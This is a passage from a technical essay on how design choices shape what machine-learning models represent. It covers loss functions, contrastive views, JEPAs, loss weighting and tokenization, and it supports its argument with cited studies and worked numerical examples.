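The larger models' answers also agreed more with human judgements, while their correlation with the phrase counts levelled off or fell. A model can evidently learn that bananas are usually yellow even though books mention green bananas more often. This is consistent with the theorem, because the distinction is useful even if people write about the usual colour in only a few contexts.

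The results depended on the prompt, however. Without the five examples, the largest GPT-3 scored 71.2% and the largest PaLM 53.0%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that longer passages may state the typical colours, in which case the larger models may have remembered more of them. Either way, scale helped with a distinction that text does contain.

Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, obtained a less favourable result with pictures and captions. They estimate that only 0.1% of the captions in LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned images, describe a spatial relation visible in the picture. The word "black" occurs in 3.2%. Nobody has asked the people who write captions to include positions, so they rarely say which animal is on the left in a photograph of a cat and a dog.

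One study tested 32 CLIP-type models, trained on between 80 million and about two billion captioned images. More data and larger models didn't help with spatial relations or with telling "before" from "after". The five standard models with separately reported scores chose the right spatial caption out of four between 26.0% and 30.6% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Counting improved with scale, and it is also more common in the captions. Greater variety alone didn't help either. A model trained with added captions translated from other languages did worse than the ordinary version of the same size on spatial relations, counting and time, though slightly better on negation.

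The researchers then asked people to caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. The instructions from COCO, a widely used caption dataset, didn't ask for any of these kinds of information, while the researchers' own asked for all of them.

| Share of captions with | COCO's instructions | The researchers' instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 8% | 14% |
| Counting | 23% | 39% |
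| Negation | 2% | 52% |
| Before or after | 2% | 44% |

The information was therefore easy to put into words, and people left it out because nobody had asked for it. When people were required to write longer captions, they added more of what they already tended to mention, but not the other kinds of information.

It is harder to show that missing captions caused the models' failures. The contrastive objective may also be to blame, since a model can usually pick the correct caption from a set of candidates without encoding which object is on the left. Kamath and colleagues tested the effect of data more directly by further training a different model on about 26,000 examples. When 39% of these involved counting, its score on the counting test rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, a small improvement over the 50.7% it reached with the same amount of ordinary data.

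Some larger commercial models already did well on these tests. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, chose the right spatial caption 98.5% of the time, so models can learn such relations. But these scores help the defender only if scale solved the problem. Because the companies don't disclose their training data, we can't rule out that somebody noticed the problem and collected the missing examples.

Newer models still make some common-sense errors. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) gave 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, questions in which a prominent detail suggests the wrong answer. The best model avoided the trap in 54.8% of cases, and most did so in well under 30%. Models often gave the wrong answer even after detecting the trap, so at least part of the failure comes from how they use what they represent, and the results are not clear evidence of missing distinctions.

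More varied data can also make a model of fixed size drop distinctions it would otherwise keep, which the defender's reply doesn't address. Dalla Riva notes that making a model larger doesn't change the entropy of the simplest encoding with no excess loss, but broadening the data can increase it. Suppose the objects in the three-bit world also come in two sizes, independently of their other properties, and a new source contains only questions about size. If the new source makes up a quarter of the corpus, the frequencies become 37.5% for shape, 22.5% for colour, 15% for position and 25% for size. With 4 bits of room, the best code keeps all four properties. But a model with room for only 3 bits, which could keep every property in the old corpus, should now drop position, the property asked about least often.

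## How the loss and the choice of views assign importance

Two developers who train on the same corpus can need different representations because they can penalise errors differently. If they train on images, they can also make different choices about which altered versions of an image the model should treat as alike. Both choices are easy to overlook when nobody labels the data, since a developer can make them without mentioning any purpose.

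### One label, three minimal representations

In *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, Nikolaou (2026) gives an example with 19 input bits. Three encode a number from 0 to 7, and the other 16 are coin flips unrelated to the label. The label is 1 if the number is at least 4 and 0 otherwise, except that noise flips it 20% of the time for even numbers and 10% for odd ones.

How much of this input a model needs depends on the loss. Under any loss, each input has a best answer, and Nikolaou proves that the minimal sufficient representation merges two inputs exactly when their best answers are the same. Under 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one, the best answer is the more likely label, so the model needs only 1 of the 19 bits, namely whether the number is at least 4. Under log-loss, the best answer is the probability that the label is 1. This probability is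 equally likely to be 10%, 20%, 80% or 90%, so the model needs 2 bits.

A third loss penalizes answering 0 when the label is 1 six times as heavily as the opposite mistake. Under this loss, the best answer is 1 whenever the probability that the label is 1 is above 1/7, or about 14%.

| Loss | Numbers that the minimal representation groups together | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0-1 loss | 0 to 3; 4 to 7 | 1 bit |
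| Missing a 1 costs six times as much | 1 and 3; all the others | 0.81 bits |
| Log-loss | 0 and 2; 1 and 3; 4 and 6; 5 and 7 | 2 bits |

Every row has the same data and target, but the first two representations can't replace each other. The first merges 1 with 2, which need different answers under the second loss, and the second merges 2 with 6, which need different answers under the first loss.

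Squared error is another loss that requires less than the full distribution when the target has more than two values. Sevetlidis explains that the best prediction under squared error is the target's average. A ticket that always pays £5 and one that pays nothing or £10 with equal odds have the same average, so a minimal representation for squared error merges them, while one for log-loss must keep them apart.

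### What log-loss counts

Log-loss has the best claim to neutrality among common losses because minimizing it requires the whole distribution of the target, which is enough for any decision about that target. In the table, the four groups for log-loss determine the groups in the other two rows. Sevetlidis notes that the same requirement holds for every strictly proper scoring rule, which is a loss whose average is lowest only when the predictor reports the true probabilities. A defender of neutrality can therefore say that the choice among these losses doesn't matter, because they all lead to the same minimal representation.

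This is correct as long as the representation has room for the whole distribution. Suppose a forecaster must predict both rain and power cuts every day but has memory for only one yes-or-no fact. Rain falls on half of all days, and a barometer reading changes its probability to either 25% or 75%. A power cut happens on 4% of days, and a notice from the power company always announces it. The table compares log-loss with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0) and is also strictly proper.

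| What the forecaster remembers | Reduction in log-loss | Reduction in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| The barometer reading | 0.19 bits | 0.063 |
| The notice about power cuts | 0.24 bits | 0.038 |

Log-loss favours the notice, while the Brier score favours the barometer. Log-loss penalises confident mistakes about rare events more heavily than the Brier score does, so it gives more weight to information that prevents them. A forecaster with room for both facts would keep both under either loss.

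Log-loss also counts each bit of surprise equally, whatever the surprise is about. Suppose an author chooses between "big" and "large" at even odds, and a chemical plant has a leak on one day in a thousand. Knowing the author's choice reduces the loss by 1 bit, while knowing whether there is a leak reduces it by an average of about 0.011 bits per day. If both questions come up once a day and the memory has room for only one of the facts, it should keep the author's choice to minimize log-loss. For the leak to take priority, errors about it would have to count more than about 88 times as much.

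Counting all surprise equally is right for someone who wants to compress the record, because log-loss measures the length of the compressed file. Most people who use a language model want something else. In Nikolaou's example, if someone already knows whether the number is at least 4, also learning whether it is odd or even reduces their log-loss by only about 2%. Under the loss that heavily penalizes missing a 1, the same information reduces their average loss by 15%.

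### Reconstructing pixels

Image models that reconstruct their input often use squared error instead of log-loss, and this favours whatever varies most. Suppose a model must summarise a scene in one number and then restore two independent quantities from it: brightness, with a variance of 100, and the position of an object, with a variance of 1. If the number encodes brightness, the model can only guess the average position, which leaves an error of 1. Encoding position instead would leave an error of 100, so the best code keeps brightness. More generally, the best linear code for squared error keeps the directions in which the data vary most, which are the ones principal component analysis finds.

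Changing the units can reverse this result. Recording the position in centimetres rather than metres raises its variance to 10,000, so the best code keeps position instead. With log-loss, a change of units adds the same constant to every predictor's loss, so it can't change which predictor is best.

Even when all the inputs have the same unit, as pixels do, large areas count for more than small ones. Suppose a sky covers 10,000 pixels that all become lighter or darker together, with a standard deviation of one brightness level. A traffic light covers 25 pixels that vary together with a standard deviation of 15 levels. The sky's total variance is 10,000 and the light's is 5,625, so a model with room for one number should encode the barely visible change in the sky.

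Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, tested how much this matters for recognising objects. They split photographs into the directions that explain most of the variance between pixels and those that explain least, and trained image classifiers on each part. The classifier trained on the top directions, which explained 90% of the variance, reached 45% accuracy on TinyImagenet, a set of small photographs. The one trained on the bottom directions, which explained only 20%, reached 55%. (The two parts overlap.) They also found that autoencoders, networks trained to reproduce their inputs, learned the top directions first and the bottom ones much more slowly. This may explain why features for recognition continue to improve long after the reconstructions look good.

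In another experiment, they trained two autoencoders on photographs in ten categories and gave one of them an additional signal about the categories. Both reconstructed the photographs equally well, but the extra signal improved recognition. For the same reconstruction error, accuracy at naming the category could range from 50% to almost 90%. Minimizing reconstruction error alone therefore did little to make the network learn the features more useful for recognition.

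These results are good evidence that squared error assigns importance, but whether the features are "uninformative" also depends on the purpose. The test used categories that people had chosen, such as kinds of animal. For someone who wants to restore old photographs or measure daylight, the top directions would probably be more informative than the bottom ones. The mismatch was also smaller for images without backgrounds, where the object causes most of the variation.

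Hiding parts of the picture, called masking, can reduce the mismatch. Balestriero and LeCun cite a result in which masking raised a masked autoencoder's accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, from about 50% to 74%. But the benefit depended on the shape and number of the hidden patches and on the dataset. In their linear analysis, masking helped with CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, but every mask larger than one pixel increased the mismatch for a set of handwritten Arabic digits. They also prove that adding random Gaussian noise of equal strength to every pixel can't help a linear model with any later task. So one can rule out some kinds of corruption without knowing the task, but choosing among the rest seems to require knowing it.

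Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, compared reconstruction with methods that match the vectors of two altered versions of an image. They solved linear versions of both exactly, for data with important and irrelevant components. A supervised learner can ignore the irrelevant components if it has enough examples. A self-supervised learner also needs the alterations to vary those components sufficiently, however much data it sees. Reconstruction needs less carefully designed alterations when the irrelevant components are small, but matching vectors is better when they are large.

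This result makes the dependence on human judgement unusually explicit. Van Assel and colleagues write that in self-supervised learning "one knows what is uninformative and should be disregarded". They prove that a learner without this knowledge can't make up for it with more data. In one of their tests, a model trained on foggy photographs separated the categories better when the researchers included artificial fog among the alterations. Somebody who wanted to study fog would have needed to leave it out of the alterations, so that the model didn't learn to ignore it.

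### Choosing what two views share

In the three-bit world, colour was not useful to a contrastive learner whose views differed in colour. The choice of views determines which observations occur together, as the time window does in the derivation of the PMI kernel.

In *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020) argue that the best views share exactly the information that a later task needs. If they share less, the representation lacks something relevant, and if they share more, it includes distractions. They tested this with videos of handwritten digits moving across background photographs. One view was a series of frames, and the other was a later image constructed to share only certain properties with the video. They then froze the network and trained a simple classifier or locator on its vectors.

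| What the two views share | Errors in naming the digit | Errors in naming the background | Average error in position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 16.8% | 88.6% | 13.6 pixels |
| Background | 88.6% | 51.7% | 16.1 pixels |
| Position | 57.9% | 87.6% | 4.0 pixels |
| Digit and position | 14.5% | 88.9% | 13.7 pixels |
| All three | 88.8% | 56.3% | 16.2 pixels |

Random guessing among ten categories gives an error of 90%. The first three rows confirm that the network learns what the views share and little else. In the last row, the views shared everything, yet the network learned about the background and almost nothing about the digit or its position. This result is more surprising, and it counts against the idea that a sufficiently broad objective avoids favoring some information over the rest. Tian and colleagues suggest that the background contained the most information and so provided a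 shortcut. Once the background identifies the matching view nearly every time, also encoding the digit hardly lowers the loss.

They also tried to find good views automatically, by training a network to transform the colours of photographs before splitting them into two views. Without labels, the results varied from run to run and the views usually shared too little information. The method worked better when the researchers used labels for 5,000 pictures to specify the task, and accuracy on that task rose from 82.4% to 86.0%. Their paper ends by comparing the choice of views with "the choice of training data and training annotations" in ordinary supervised learning.

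A badly chosen view can do considerable damage. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, point out that a model trained to ignore colour will struggle to tell red cars from yellow ones. When they added rotated views to the training of a standard contrastive model, its accuracy at recognising which way a picture had been turned fell from 61.1% to 43.3%, and its accuracy at naming objects fell from 81.0% to 79.4%. Training a model to ignore rotation is harmless for aerial photographs, which have no natural top, but it removes the information a program needs to display holiday pictures the right way up.

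Their remedy is perhaps the best argument that using views needn't mean choosing which information to keep. They trained a network with several outputs, each sensitive to one kind of alteration and insensitive to the others, so the shared layers must preserve all the information. A later task can then use whichever features are relevant. Handling colour and rotation this way raised accuracy on a collection of 1,010 species from 36.2% to 44.0%, and joining the separate outputs into a larger representation raised it to 46.1%.

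The remedy postpones the choice only for properties the designer has listed, and properties still compete for space in the representation. With a representation of the ordinary size, accuracy at naming common objects fell from 81.0% to 79.2%, and it took the larger representation to bring it back to 81.2%. Making the network sensitive to rotation improved its results on photographs taken from unusual angles but worsened them on blurred and noisy pictures.

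In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) prove that an ideal learner of this kind recovers all the "content" of an image and none of its "style", up to an invertible relabelling. The proof assumes, among other things, that the hidden factors determine the image smoothly and reversibly, and that every style factor has some chance of changing between views. Content here means whatever the alterations leave unchanged, and style means whatever they can change. The developer's choice of alterations therefore decides what counts as content, so the theorem doesn't show that the learner is neutral. If the developer varies shape and leaves the lighting alone, for example, lighting becomes content. The researchers say that the design of the alterations arguably amounts to weak supervision.

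However, developers don't fully control the result. The same paper tested common alterations on computer-generated pictures of seven kinds of object. The table shows the accuracy at naming the object (guessing would score 0.14) and the share of variation explained (R²) for the other properties.

| Difference between the views | Kind of object | Object's position | Object's hue | Background hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
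| Distorted colours | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Small crops and distorted colours | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

With small crops alone, the network encoded the background hue and apparently nothing else, because hue was enough to match two crops of the same picture. When the researchers also distorted the colours, the network had to match the crops another way. It then learned the kind of object perfectly and the position fairly well, although cropping was supposed to remove position. *Self-Supervised Learning from Structural Invariance* (2026) describes the same shortcut for weakly altered photographs, whose low-level statistics are enough to satisfy the objective. So a representation can emphasise something that no developer intended, but it still isn't neutral, because the emphasis comes from the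 set of alterations. Developers usually change that set when they dislike the result.

*Variance Fingerprints* (Smith, 2026) uses this influence deliberately. It varies the strength of each alteration from picture to picture and records it, so that a learner can separate factors that respond differently. In simple images, alterations aimed at known factors aligned the representation better with those factors. The learner doesn't need to be given the match between alterations and parts of its representation, but someone must still decide which factors to target, and that requires knowing what they are.

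### Predicting the representation instead of the picture

Joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs, try to avoid both hand-made views and the reconstruction of irrelevant pixels. An encoder f turns each observation x into a vector, and a predictor g tries to predict the next vector from the current one. The loss is

E ‖g(f(xₜ)) − f(xₜ₊₁)‖² + λR,

where R is a penalty that prevents the encoder from giving every observation the same vector, and λ is its weight. The encoder produces both the input of the prediction and its target. It can therefore lower the loss by leaving out whatever is hard to predict, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind. According to *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026), I-JEPA, a version for still images, learns more meaningful features than pixel prediction does and needs no hand-crafted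 alterations.

This seems promising for neutrality, because nobody has to list what the model may ignore. Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, work out what an ideally trained JEPA keeps. Among all sets of features S that fill the available room exactly, it represents one for which the current values carry the most information about the next values of the same set:

maximise I(Sₜ ; Sₜ₊₁).

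Earlier accounts judged each feature by whether its own future was predictable. Levy and colleagues argue that one has to judge whole sets of features. Their example is a traffic light that changes at random. Keeping the light adds an unpredictable element to the target, but its current colour may predict whether a cyclist will stop, so it can be worth keeping if the representation also includes the cyclist.

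A small example shows what this rule favours. At each step a light is red or green at random, and a cyclist rides exactly when the light was green one step earlier. Two pixels flicker at random. Some videos also have a watermark, which takes one of four equally likely forms and stays the same throughout the video.

| Room in the representation | Watermark in the videos | Best set to represent | Information about its own future |
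|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | no | light and cyclist | 1 bit |
| 2 bits | yes | watermark | 2 bits |
| 4 bits | yes | light, cyclist and watermark | 3 bits |

The flickering pixels are never encoded, as the designers of JEPAs intended. But adding a watermark displaces both the light and the cyclist from the smaller representation, because a constant pattern is perfectly predictable. Levy and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which even a small pattern that stayed fixed within each sequence took up most of a trained model's representation.

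The example also shows how this objective differs from forecasting a fixed set of channels. A forecaster that has 2 bits of memory and must predict the entire next frame would save 2 bits by remembering either the whole watermark or the light and half of the watermark. A JEPA has to predict only what it represents, so it gains nothing from remembering the light unless it also uses memory for the cyclist.

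Several design decisions led to the cyclist's omission, although nobody intended it. The designer sets the size of the representation, selects the recordings, and chooses the time between observations. That interval determines what seems stable, and Levy and colleagues use it to explain why a model of the video game Pong encoded the slowly changing score and suppressed the fast-moving ball. They also cite an experiment by Pendharkar (2026) in which a random visual cue determined which action would earn a reward. The training objective did not include the reward, and the cue was barely detectable in the representation because it was unpredictable, even though the player needed it to choose the right action.

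Levy and colleagues tested their account on sequences of small photographs arranged in collages, using representations with only three dimensions. A random binary signal became easier to read from the representation as it became more useful for predicting which photograph would change. In another test, strengthening the connection between two photographs made the model represent them better and an unchanged competing pair worse. These tests are small and artificial, and the researchers leave measuring the size of such effects in large models to future work.

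They also suggest that a JEPA that receives an agent's actions as an extra input will favour things the agent can affect. Nobody has tested this with real actions. If it is correct, a robot arm and a security camera observing the same room could learn different representations, each suited to its device's purpose.

### Weights that developers set openly

Sometimes the importance is a number in the training code. Levy and colleagues gave the prediction loss a weight of 0.9 and the penalty against collapse a weight of 0.1. They also added a third term for reconstructing one of four photographs. When this term had its largest weight, the model represented the photograph's predictive partner almost as well as the photograph itself, although the term did not include the partner. The 2026 experiment with language models similarly counted errors on one kind of text twice as heavily.

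Developers train diffusion models, which generate most current AI images, by adding different amounts of noise to pictures and having a network remove it. The loss gives each noise level a weight. Heavy noise hides everything except the rough layout, so those examples mainly teach layout, while light noise leaves only fine texture to restore. Ho, Jain and Abbeel, whose 2020 paper made these models popular, compared two sets of weights. The weights derived from the likelihood of the data, which is log-loss again, gave better compression. Simpler weights, which emphasized the lightest noise less, gave better-looking pictures, and the researchers preferred them for generating images.

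Language-model developers can weight individual tokens too. When they train a model to answer questions, they commonly leave the question's tokens out of the loss. In 2024, Lin and colleagues trained only on tokens that their model predicted much worse than a reference model did. They had trained the reference model on carefully selected text, so their judgement of which text was good influenced the weight of every token in the larger corpus.

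### When weights make no difference

Defenders of neutrality have a good reply to many of these examples. Write the average loss as

Σ p(x) w(x) L(a, x),

where p(x) is how often an input x occurs, w(x) is its weight and L(a, x) is the expected loss of giving the answer a to it. A model with no limit on its capacity can choose the best answer for each input separately. Multiplying an input's term by 5 makes the term larger but doesn't change which answer minimises it. So positive weights leave the ideal predictions unchanged, and with them the minimal sufficient representation, just as the unlimited-capacity result says for frequencies.

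The reply works for the noise levels in a diffusion model, provided the network can tell how much noise a picture contains. It also works for the units in the brightness and position example, because a model with room for two numbers keeps both quantities whatever their variances. For choices like these, the defender can reasonably say that the importance they assign is temporary and will matter less as models grow.

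It doesn't cover weights that depend on what happens next. Suppose a word has a 20% chance of following a text, and errors count four times as much whenever that word does follow. The forecast with the lowest weighted log-loss is then

(4 × 0.2) / (4 × 0.2 + 0.8) = 50%.

If the same word has a 50% chance of following another text and carries no extra weight there, the best forecast is the same for both texts. A minimal representation then merges the two texts, whereas ordinary log-loss would keep them separate. The method of Lin and colleagues selects tokens partly by which token actually occurred, so it can also change the ideal predictions. The reply also doesn't cover a weight of zero, because training then places no requirement on the answer.

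Nor does the reply apply to the other choices in this table.

| Choice by the developer | What an ideal model with unlimited room no longer needs |
|---|---|
| 0-1 loss instead of log-loss | how likely the best guess is to be right |
| Squared error instead of log-loss | everything about the target except its average |
| Views with different colours | colour |
| Rotated views | which way up the picture is |

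Each of these changes the task the model is trained on, and a larger model will only do the new task better. A larger network might happen to retain colour anyway, but nothing in the objective requires it to.

Ordinary next-token training avoids most of these problems. It uses log-loss, doesn't alter the text to create views, and normally gives every token it scores the same positive weight. The defender's case is therefore stronger for language models than for most image models. But actual language models have limited capacity, and log-loss still helps determine which distinctions they drop because it counts every bit equally.

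## How tokenization assigns importance

Next-token training weights every token it scores equally, but someone first has to decide what a token is. A tokenizer is a program that cuts text into tokens. Developers usually build it from a sample of text before training the model, then leave it unchanged.

### Building a tokenizer

Most current language models use a version of byte-pair encoding (BPE), which Philip Gage published in 1994 as a way to compress data. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted it to text. The algorithm starts with single characters. It counts all pairs of neighbouring units in a sample of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new unit, and repeats this as many times as the developer specifies. It doesn't join units across word boundaries.

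Suppose a sample from a field guide contains "wolf" five times, "woods" three times and "sofa" twice. The letters "w" and "o" occur together eight times, more often than any other pair, so the tokenizer first merges them into "wo". The remaining pairs in "wolf" occur five times each and all others at most three times, so after two more merges "wolf" is a single unit, while "sofa" still takes four. If a sample of household captions instead contains "sofa" five times, "soap" three times and "wolf" twice, the same number of merges makes "sofa" a single unit and leaves "wolf" as four.

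The units also depend on the algorithm. WordPiece joins the pair with the highest pointwise mutual information (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025, *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*). The same statistic appeared in the derivation of a shared kernel. In the field-guide sample, WordPiece would start by joining "d" and "s", because "d" never occurs without an "s" after it.

*The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) measured the sample's influence at a realistic scale. Serval trained tokenizers with 50,000 units on 48 million bytes of European Parliament proceedings, varying only the share of French. With no French in the sample, French text needed about 1.8 times as many tokens as the same content in English. The ratio fell to 1.17 when a quarter of the sample was French, and to about 0.75 at the highest share of French.

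But the mix of languages in the training data doesn't fully explain why token counts differ between languages. In *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained about 7,000 tokenizers, each on one of 97 languages. Some languages still needed many more tokens than others when the researchers controlled for the amount and content of the data and for vocabulary size. Choosing a suitable vocabulary size for each language reduced the differences, as did changing the rules that split text before merging starts.

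### Why the cut should make no difference

A defender of neutrality can reply that a good tokenizer is lossless, so the choice of units shouldn't matter. By the chain rule, the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its parts, each given the parts before it. Suppose an ideal predictor gives the single token "wolf" a probability of 1/8 after some text. If the tokens are "wo" and "lf" instead, it might give "wo" a probability of 1/4 and then "lf" 1/2, which also multiply to 1/8. The total log-loss is 3 bits either way, with "wo" contributing 2 bits and "lf" 1 bit when the word is split.

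If several token sequences v spell the same string c, the probability of the string is the sum over all of them:

p(c) = Σ p(v).

Lesci and colleagues prove that, if training always produced perfect models, adding a unit to the vocabulary would not affect the probability of its characters.

The argument also covers the distinctions an ideal model needs. In Dalla Riva's theorem, the simplest encoding without excess loss merges world states that lead to the same next-token forecasts in every training context. If the training contexts include every prefix of every document, the merged states also give the same probabilities to whole documents. A different lossless tokenization doesn't change those probabilities, so it doesn't change which states the encoding merges.

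However, the way text is cut into tokens can change an ideal predictor's last layer. By the result of Roeder and colleagues, that layer gives two texts the same vector exactly when they have the same next-token probabilities. Suppose one text always continues with "wolves" and another with "wool". If each word is a single token, the last layer must give the texts different vectors. If the tokens are letters, the next token is "w" in both cases, so the vectors are the same. They need to differ only when the network predicts the third letter.

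### One segmentation and imperfect models

Developers normally train on only one standard segmentation of each text, and they usually score a text by that segmentation alone because summing the probabilities of all possible segmentations exactly is impractical. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) proves that computing this sum is #P-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

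Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, estimated that including the omitted terms would change the log-likelihood by at most 0.5% in most cases, though by more for text with long, complex words. A small change is expected for models that have seen only standard segmentations. This result doesn't show that training on a different segmentation would have produced the same probabilities.

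Lesci and colleagues tested that more directly. If a tokenizer's vocabulary ends with the 32,000th candidate, the next candidate is almost equally frequent but doesn't get a token. The researchers compared candidates just above and below the cutoff to estimate the effect of having a token. Having one raised the probability of a candidate's characters by up to 17 times in models with fewer than 100 million parameters, and by about 2.7 times in models with 850 million. The smaller effect in the larger models is encouraging for the defender, but the effect also grew during training, and even the larger models are small by current standards.

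Tokenization lets a model encode frequent text in fewer bits per byte even before training. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, consider untrained models that give every token the same probability. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, such a model needs about 17 bits to encode each token. The tokenizer of Meta's language model Llama 3 has a vocabulary of this size and averages 4.57 bytes per token on English, according to Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) in *Compute Optimal Tokenization*. English would therefore take 3.7 bits per byte, while text that the tokenizer had to split into single bytes would take 17. If the vocabulary instead contained every possible block of a fixed number of bytes, all text would take 8 bits per byte.

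Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no score for comparing tokenizers can meet three natural requirements at once: only the true distribution scores best, equal predictions get equal scores, and untrained models tie whatever their tokenizers, which would remove this advantage. Loss per byte meets the first two but not the third. Subtracting each model's untrained score makes untrained models tie, but equal predictions can then get different scores. Anyone choosing a score therefore has to decide which requirement to give up.

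### What an average over tokens counts

Suppose a tokenizer splits one 1,000-byte document into 250 tokens and another of the same size into 500. If the developer averages the loss over all 750 tokens, the second document gets two thirds of the weight, measured by its share of the terms. For an untrained model that gives every token the same probability, it also accounts for two thirds of the loss.

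But this doesn't mean information in the second document counts twice as much. By the chain rule, an ideal predictor's total loss on a document is the same however the document is split into tokens, so a finer split produces more loss terms but smaller ones. The next table shows how much the loss falls if the model learns something that saves 10 bits on one of the documents.

| How the developer averages | Saving on the 250-token document | Saving on the 500-token document |
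|---|---|---|
| Over all 750 tokens | 0.013 bits | 0.013 bits |
| Within each document, then across the two | 0.02 bits | 0.01 bits |

With the second method, a bit in the finely cut document counts half as much. If the model has room for only one of the two facts, it should keep the one about the first document. Drawing equal numbers of tokens from two sources has the same effect, because the budget then covers half as much text from the more finely cut source. A developer can avoid this by measuring the sources in bytes, but then has to decide whether equal numbers of bytes should get equal weight.

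### Differences between languages

Actual languages can differ by much more than a factor of two. Petrov et al. (2023) found that some needed up to 15 times as many tokens as others for the same content. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) used 2,009 translated sentences to compare newer tokenizers on 25 combinations of Indian languages and scripts. The table gives the number of tokens relative to English for four of them. Sarvam is an Indian company that builds models for Indian languages.

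| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Sarvam-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
| Bengali | 5.90 | 1.72 | 1.21 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 1.43 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | 1.81 |

GPT-5 uses the same tokenizer as GPT-4o, so these differences persist in newer models. They also affect languages with plenty of text online. Serval found that French needed 31% to 58% more tokens than English on seven tokenizers of widely used 2026 models, while simplified Chinese ranged from 5% fewer to 40% more. The French figure is higher partly because the translations had 18% more characters than the English originals.

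Splitting text into more tokens also reduces how much of it fits into a context window, the stretch of text that a model can use at once, because developers set the window's length in tokens. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, a window of 128,000 tokens holds as much content in Odia as about 25,500 tokens would hold in English, and as much in Santali as about 9,300 would. The model can't use a clue outside the window to predict the next token, so training on such windows doesn't reward retaining it.

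### Arithmetic, spelling and other tests

A tokenizer can make a simple task like addition harder by splitting numbers in inconvenient places. If it groups digits in threes from the left, 12345 becomes "123" and "45". To add 678, which is a single token, the model has to add the 6 to the last digit of "123" and the 78 to "45". If the tokenizer groups from the right, 12345 becomes "12" and "345", and the model can add 345 and 678, then carry 1 to "12". Schaeffer and Koyejo cite Singh and Strouse (2024) on how tokenization affects arithmetic.

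How much this matters in recent models is less clear. Schaeffer and Koyejo examined 85 versions of one network from 2026, trained with different tokenizers on the same documents in the same order. On four tests, including the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, scores varied only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much between tokenizers as between repeated runs. But these models had at most 1.6 billion parameters and may have solved too few problems for a difference to show. Serval's tokenizer groups digits in threes to save tokens, but he leaves its effect on arithmetic to future tests.

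Spelling provides stronger evidence. If "wolf" is a single token, the model receives only the token's number in the vocabulary and has to learn from other text which letters the word contains. The tokenizer is lossless, so the letters can be recovered in principle, but information about them rarely helps to predict the next token. Counting the letters in a word depends on the same information.

*Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo et al., 2026) compared models that read ordinary tokens with models that read single bytes, trained on about the same amount of text. On CUTE, a test of spelling and changing words letter by letter, the token models scored 69.9% with 200 million parameters and 80.8% with 3 billion. The byte models scored 99.2% and 99.9%. The effect therefore persists in models trained in 2026, at least at these sizes, though it shrinks as the models get larger.

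Tokens can also help a model learn something it misses in the raw characters. Rajaraman, Jiao and Ramchandran (2024), in *Toward a Theory of Tokenization in LLMs*, trained transformers on sequences of zeros and ones in which each symbol differed from the one two places earlier with probability 0.8. The best possible log-loss is 0.72 bits per symbol. Without tokenization, the transformers remained near 1 bit, the loss they would get by treating the symbols as independent. With a BPE vocabulary of ten tokens, much smaller transformers came close to the best possible loss.

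Even the successful transformers made little use of earlier tokens and mostly predicted each token from its overall frequency. This works because a token can contain the pattern. With tokens of ten symbols, for example, predicting by frequency gives a loss of 1 bit for each of the first two symbols and 0.72 bits for each of the other eight, an average of 0.78 bits per symbol. The tokenizer had already learned much of what the transformer would otherwise have had to learn.

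This failure probably reflects how those transformers learned, not a general limit on models that read characters. Rajaraman and colleagues mention earlier work in which restricting the context window solved the problem. In the 2026 experiments, byte models also predicted ordinary text better than token models with the same number of parameters. But Wang and colleagues gave the byte models two aids that bring back units longer than a byte. The models processed bytes in groups of four for the first 30% of training, and throughout training they received additional vectors for short byte sequences.

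Dividing a picture into square patches for a vision model involves a similar choice. A picture 224 pixels wide and high becomes 196 patches if each is 16 pixels wide, or 784 if each is 8 pixels wide. A large sky fills more patches than a traffic light, even though nobody derives the patches from frequencies in a sample. Smaller patches let the network compare details that would otherwise lie inside a single patch, but they require more computation.

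The evidence from 2026 on patches is indirect. Wang and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter byte model scored 42.4% on a test of reading text in pictures, compared with 34.7% for the token model. The two types did about equally well on broader tests with pictures. The researchers changed how the model divided text, not pictures, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of patch size.

Some differences between tokenizers may matter little for what a model knows. Schaeffer and Koyejo analysed 49 models on multiple-choice questions, including models from *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025), a collection built to isolate the tokenizer's effect. They split the loss on the correct answer into the loss for giving any listed answer and the loss for choosing the right one among them. Changing the tokenizer mostly affected the first part. This supports the defender, though when the models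 had to answer with a letter, they all performed at chance, so their choices had little room to differ.

### Letting the network make the cuts

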